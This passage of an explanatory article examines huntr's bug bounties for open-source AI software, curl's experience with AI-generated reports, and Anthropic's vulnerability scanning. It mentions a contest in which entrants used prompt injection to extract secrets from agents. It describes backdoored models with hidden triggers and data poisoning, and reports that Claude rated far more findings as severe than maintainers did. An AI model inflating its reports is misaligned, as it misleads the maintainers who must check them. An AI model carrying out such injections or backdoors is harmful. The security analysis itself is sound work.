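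Huntr stopped taking open-source reports on 30 June and locked the programme on 31 July. Any report still unprocessed by then would stay private and earn no further payment. Maintainers could read their old reports until 30 August, and huntr advised them to move to other services, such as GitHub's. It said a major aim was to relieve maintainers of triage, and some were clearly tired of it. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, told researchers in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports through huntr.

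Huntr kept its model file programme but weakened its assurances about it. In June it promised to give ample notice of any change and to process every pending report before moving the programme to contests. By August it had removed both promises and said only that the programme would stay while it assessed the launch.

Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), a $15,000 contest that ended on 14 September, shows how different the new work is. Contestants had to make three agents reveal secrets, such as the names of the internal tools behind a fashion retailer's customer assistant. They had to type every attack by hand. On the main leaderboard, first place won up to $1,600 and contestants ranked below 30th won nothing.

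These attacks are prompt injection and prompt extraction, which mostly lie outside the supply chain. The targets belong to huntr, so a successful attack does not lead to a fix in any open-source library. Palo Alto Networks may still learn from it how to protect its customers' agents, and huntr says it is helping to strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS. But the 2020 plan was to pay people to examine neglected shared code, and the contests instead have them test one company's agents.

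## Does crowdsourced bug hunting work for open-source AI software?

Researchers have found many real flaws in open-source AI software through huntr. It is harder to tell whether their findings made the software safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone checks the report, writes a fix and gets users to install it. Most of the independent research on huntr comes from one group at the University of California, Irvine, which first studied the maintainers who received reports and then studied the reports.

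### What maintainers thought of it

Ayala and colleagues ran three linked studies in early 2024. They asked 51 maintainers to list the benefits and difficulties of reviewing bounty reports, and the platform features they liked or wanted. They drew up 40 items from the answers, which 90 maintainers rated by importance. Finally, they interviewed 17 of the first 51 maintainers for nearly an hour each.

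The maintainers most valued receiving reports in private, followed by having more people look at their code. Their biggest difficulty was hunters who cared more about money or CVEs than about security, followed by pressure to review reports quickly. They most wanted a way to bring in security experts or other maintainers to help with a review.

Some of these rankings were very close. The researchers gave each item a score, and the chance that a maintainer prefers one item to another is the first item's score divided by the sum of both scores. Private reporting scored 0.155 and extra scrutiny 0.142, so a maintainer would prefer private reporting about 52% of the time. A maintainer would prefer it to networking, the lowest-ranked benefit at 0.061, about 72% of the time.

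Low-quality reports were the most commonly listed difficulty (22 of 51 maintainers) but ranked only fifth in importance. Eleven of the 17 interviewees had received reports that overstated a flaw's severity. One said hunters would "just check off all the maximums" in the hope of a bigger reward. But three said outside attention had uncovered old flaws, some dating back ten years.

The first survey and the interviews covered only maintainers who had confirmed and patched a flaw reported through huntr. Maintainers who received only bad reports, ignored huntr's messages or never managed a fix were left out, and they probably think less of huntr. Participation was voluntary, and the 51 replies came from a pool covering 558 projects. The study is therefore a good guide to what reviewing is like when a report leads to a fix, but it can't show how often that happens. Most of the reports also predate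 huntr's move to AI, so the findings concern open-source software in general.

### What happened to flaws in AI projects

The main source on crowdsourced bug hunting for AI software is a conference poster with preliminary results, *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 public huntr reports and compared those on AI projects, published between September 2023 and February 2025, with older reports on other software.

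About 72% of the AI flaws were rated high or critical, compared with 25% of all flaws in the National Vulnerability Database in 2022. This does not show that AI software has worse flaws, because huntr discouraged trivial reports and hunters had a financial reason to rate their findings as severe. A comparison with huntr's own reports on other software would be fairer, since those went through a similar process.

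The types of flaw were mostly familiar. The most common, at 11.3%, was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. Poor access control, denial of service and command injection came next. This supports the huntr triagers who said hunting for bugs in AI tools was much like hunting anywhere else.

Only about 3% of AI reports had a review turnaround of a month or less, but about 85% had one of three months or less, and the average was 85.7 days. Ayala and Garcia do not define turnaround. The data they list include the dates of reporting and disclosure, but no date on which a maintainer reviewed or fixed the flaw. If they measured from report to disclosure, huntr's practice of publishing after 90 days would produce this bunching. The figures would then reflect huntr's publishing schedule more than how fast maintainers worked, which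 would weaken the poster's finding that AI flaws take longer to resolve than others.

The fix rates matter more. Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5% were still unfixed after disclosure, whereas 99.7% of the flaws in other software had a fix. Ayala and Garcia suggest that AI flaws are harder to repair, but path traversal is no harder to repair in an AI tool than in a web shop. Another possible explanation is that huntr used to publish most reports only once a fix existed, in which case almost every older public report would count as fixed. Even without the comparison, the AI figure is poor, since those flaws were already public.

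### Do bounties add work without adding people?

Ellis and Bollampalli, in *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, examined this problem for the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund that supports open-source software. They measured how well 3,707 active GitHub projects kept up with their work, and analysed 980 reports from the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme in which companies pay for flaws found in selected open-source projects. They also drew on 22 interviews from 2024 with maintainers and others in open-source security, and 42 from an earlier study of bounties.

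Ellis and Bollampalli concluded that a bounty can help a mature project but may harm a struggling one, and their advice was "Bounty last, not first". Most projects were already taking longer to deal with problems, and a bounty brings more reports to check. A platform can't easily do that checking, because it takes detailed knowledge of the project. Hunters also don't often become regular contributors. Of the 340 people with a successful report in the Internet Bug Bounty, 61% had only one. Some interviewees also feared that paying strangers would annoy volunteers who did everything else for free.

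One of their arguments for bounties is weak. They found that many projects spent most of their response time identifying flaws, and suggested that bounties could speed this up. But they measured how long a project took to notice that an already published CVE affected it, while bounties mostly pay for finding unpublished flaws.

Huntr's staff ruled on reports when maintainers didn't respond, and it paid for fixes as well as findings, which is fairer than paying only the finder. But the fix for a $1,500 flaw usually earned only $375, for which a maintainer had to understand the problem, repair it and make sure nothing else broke. Maintainers earned nothing for reviewing invalid reports. The money may have been welcome, but it didn't give volunteers with jobs and families more time, and about half the AI flaws still went unfixed.

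Ellis and Bollampalli recommend pairing bounties with general funding for maintenance. The Internet Bug Bounty partly does this by giving the project a share of each reward to spend as it likes. But the project receives that money only when someone finds a flaw, and most of the work that prevents flaws happens at other times.

### AI joins the hunt

Nygate gave the RSA talk in May 2024, when finding a new flaw still usually took a skilled person. Protect AI helped change this in October 2024 by releasing Vulnhuntr, a free tool that uses a language model to trace user input through a Python program and look for places where that input could do harm. The company said the tool had found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in popular projects, and it invited users to submit flaws they found to huntr for a bounty.

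DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested whether AI could also do the repairs. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, teams used their own AI systems to search open-source projects supplied by the organisers, as Stenberg describes in *A gold ceremony to remember*. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws planted for the contest, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. The result was impressive, but the organisers could score the answers because they knew where the planted flaws were, whereas a maintainer who receives a report from a stranger has to work out whether it is right.

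The best-documented example of what followed is curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, was enthusiastic about bounties in 2024, telling Ellis and Bollampalli that curl's programme had brought in more good reports and found more flaws than paid audits, at a much lower cost. He closed the programme in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Many of the reports were AI-written nonsense that still took time to read.

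Reports fell at first, though Stenberg warned in February that it was too early to draw conclusions. They then rose sharply, even though curl no longer paid for them. In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). The reports were also much better. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 15–16%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Better AI models probably explain much of the improvement. Removing the reward may also have helped by discouraging people who sent in anything that might earn money, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

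Curl's maintainers found good reports harder to cope with than bad ones, because they couldn't dismiss the good ones. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced an October release that would fix 22 flaws at once. From 26 October, curl asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. Maintainers in the Irvine study had valued private reporting more than anything else, but curl's experienced team gave up part of it to get more help.

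### Finding, checking and fixing

In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from a free scanning service for open-source projects run by Anthropic, the AI company, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported what the maintainers made of them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
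| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently tightened their definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the vulnerability count somewhat. Some of the suggested fixes were almost right, but most needed human work, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

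In September, an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find something much more important, a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. It was only the third flaw the curl project had rated high severity since 2021. Many people and tools had already searched curl's code, so even well-tested software can still have serious flaws worth paying to find.

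Across open-source software as a whole, Anthropic has reported vulnerabilities much faster than they have been patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted totals of 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers and 97 patched as of 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, and 629 had patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of the reports were recent and fixes take time, so the patched share should rise further.

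Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. The firms judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits its pace. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

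An outside check also found problems with the ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings from Anthropic's model, Claude, with maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own published records. Maintainers said human hunters on huntr inflated severity for money. Claude seems to inflate it without a financial incentive, so maintainers have to recheck the ratings in both cases.

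For ordinary software flaws, then, the scarce resource is now the time of people who know the code well enough to check reports and fix the flaws. The evidence for this is strongest in large, established projects. Small AI tools may never have been searched carefully, and an AI scan of one would probably find many flaws. But a tool with one part-time maintainer is also least able to deal with the results. Money for repairs would help more than another bounty. In August 2026, Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) reported would pay for patching as well as scanning. Credits can pay for AI to draft a fix, but a person still has to review it.

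### What the counts can show

A high CVE count, like those huntr's owners have cited, doesn't show how many flaws remain, whether users installed the fixes, or whether anyone would have exploited the flaws. The count can also rise because more people are looking. Curl, for example, may publish a record of close to 50 CVEs in 2026, though its code has hardly become worse in a year.

The total depends on how strictly each organisation decides which bugs qualify for a CVE. Curl is a CNA, like huntr, and Stenberg describes a bug that curl fixed in December 2025 without assigning a CVE, because an attack would have needed a very unlikely set of conditions. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl more than four months after the dispute began. A less strict CNA might have assigned a CVE for the same bug. Stenberg also points out that each curl CVE makes security teams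 around the world check and update their systems, so a needless one creates unnecessary work.

Users may not hear about a flaw even after it gets a CVE. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVEs for AI flaws in their data were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, partly because of a backlog. Projects that rely on the database for alerts might never have received one about these flaws.

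Counts of CVEs or members are weaker measures of safety than the share of flaws fixed before publication, the time from report to fix, and the number of serious flaws a new team finds when it searches the same code.

### What a bounty for software flaws misses

Some of the dangers Nygate's employers describe are not software flaws. Suppose someone trains a model for sorting chest X-rays so that it labels a scan as routine whenever a small white square appears in one corner. The file loads safely, the library that opens it works correctly, and the model does well on ordinary test images, so a hospital could use it for years without noticing the problem.

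A bounty hunter would have trouble finding a backdoor in a trained model, because nothing in the code is wrong and the number of possible triggers is enormous. Proving sabotage would also be difficult, because a model that misreads some scans may just be inaccurate. Changing a line of code wouldn't correct the behaviour, so someone would have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

Poisoned data raises similar problems. An attacker might alter a few hundred images in a collection of millions, and the effect would appear only after someone had trained a model on the collection. A hunter might have to pay for that training to demonstrate the harm, which could easily cost more than huntr's top reward of $3,000. Huntr's programme for model files doesn't solve this, because it pays for files that attack the software loading them, not for what a model has learned.

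A bounty on open-source libraries does not cover hijacked account names because only the model hub can change its rules on reusing names. A hub could offer its own bounty for such weaknesses. Hidden behaviour is harder to cover. An organiser could plant triggers in some models and pay whoever found them. This might produce better detection methods, but someone would still have to apply them to the models people download.
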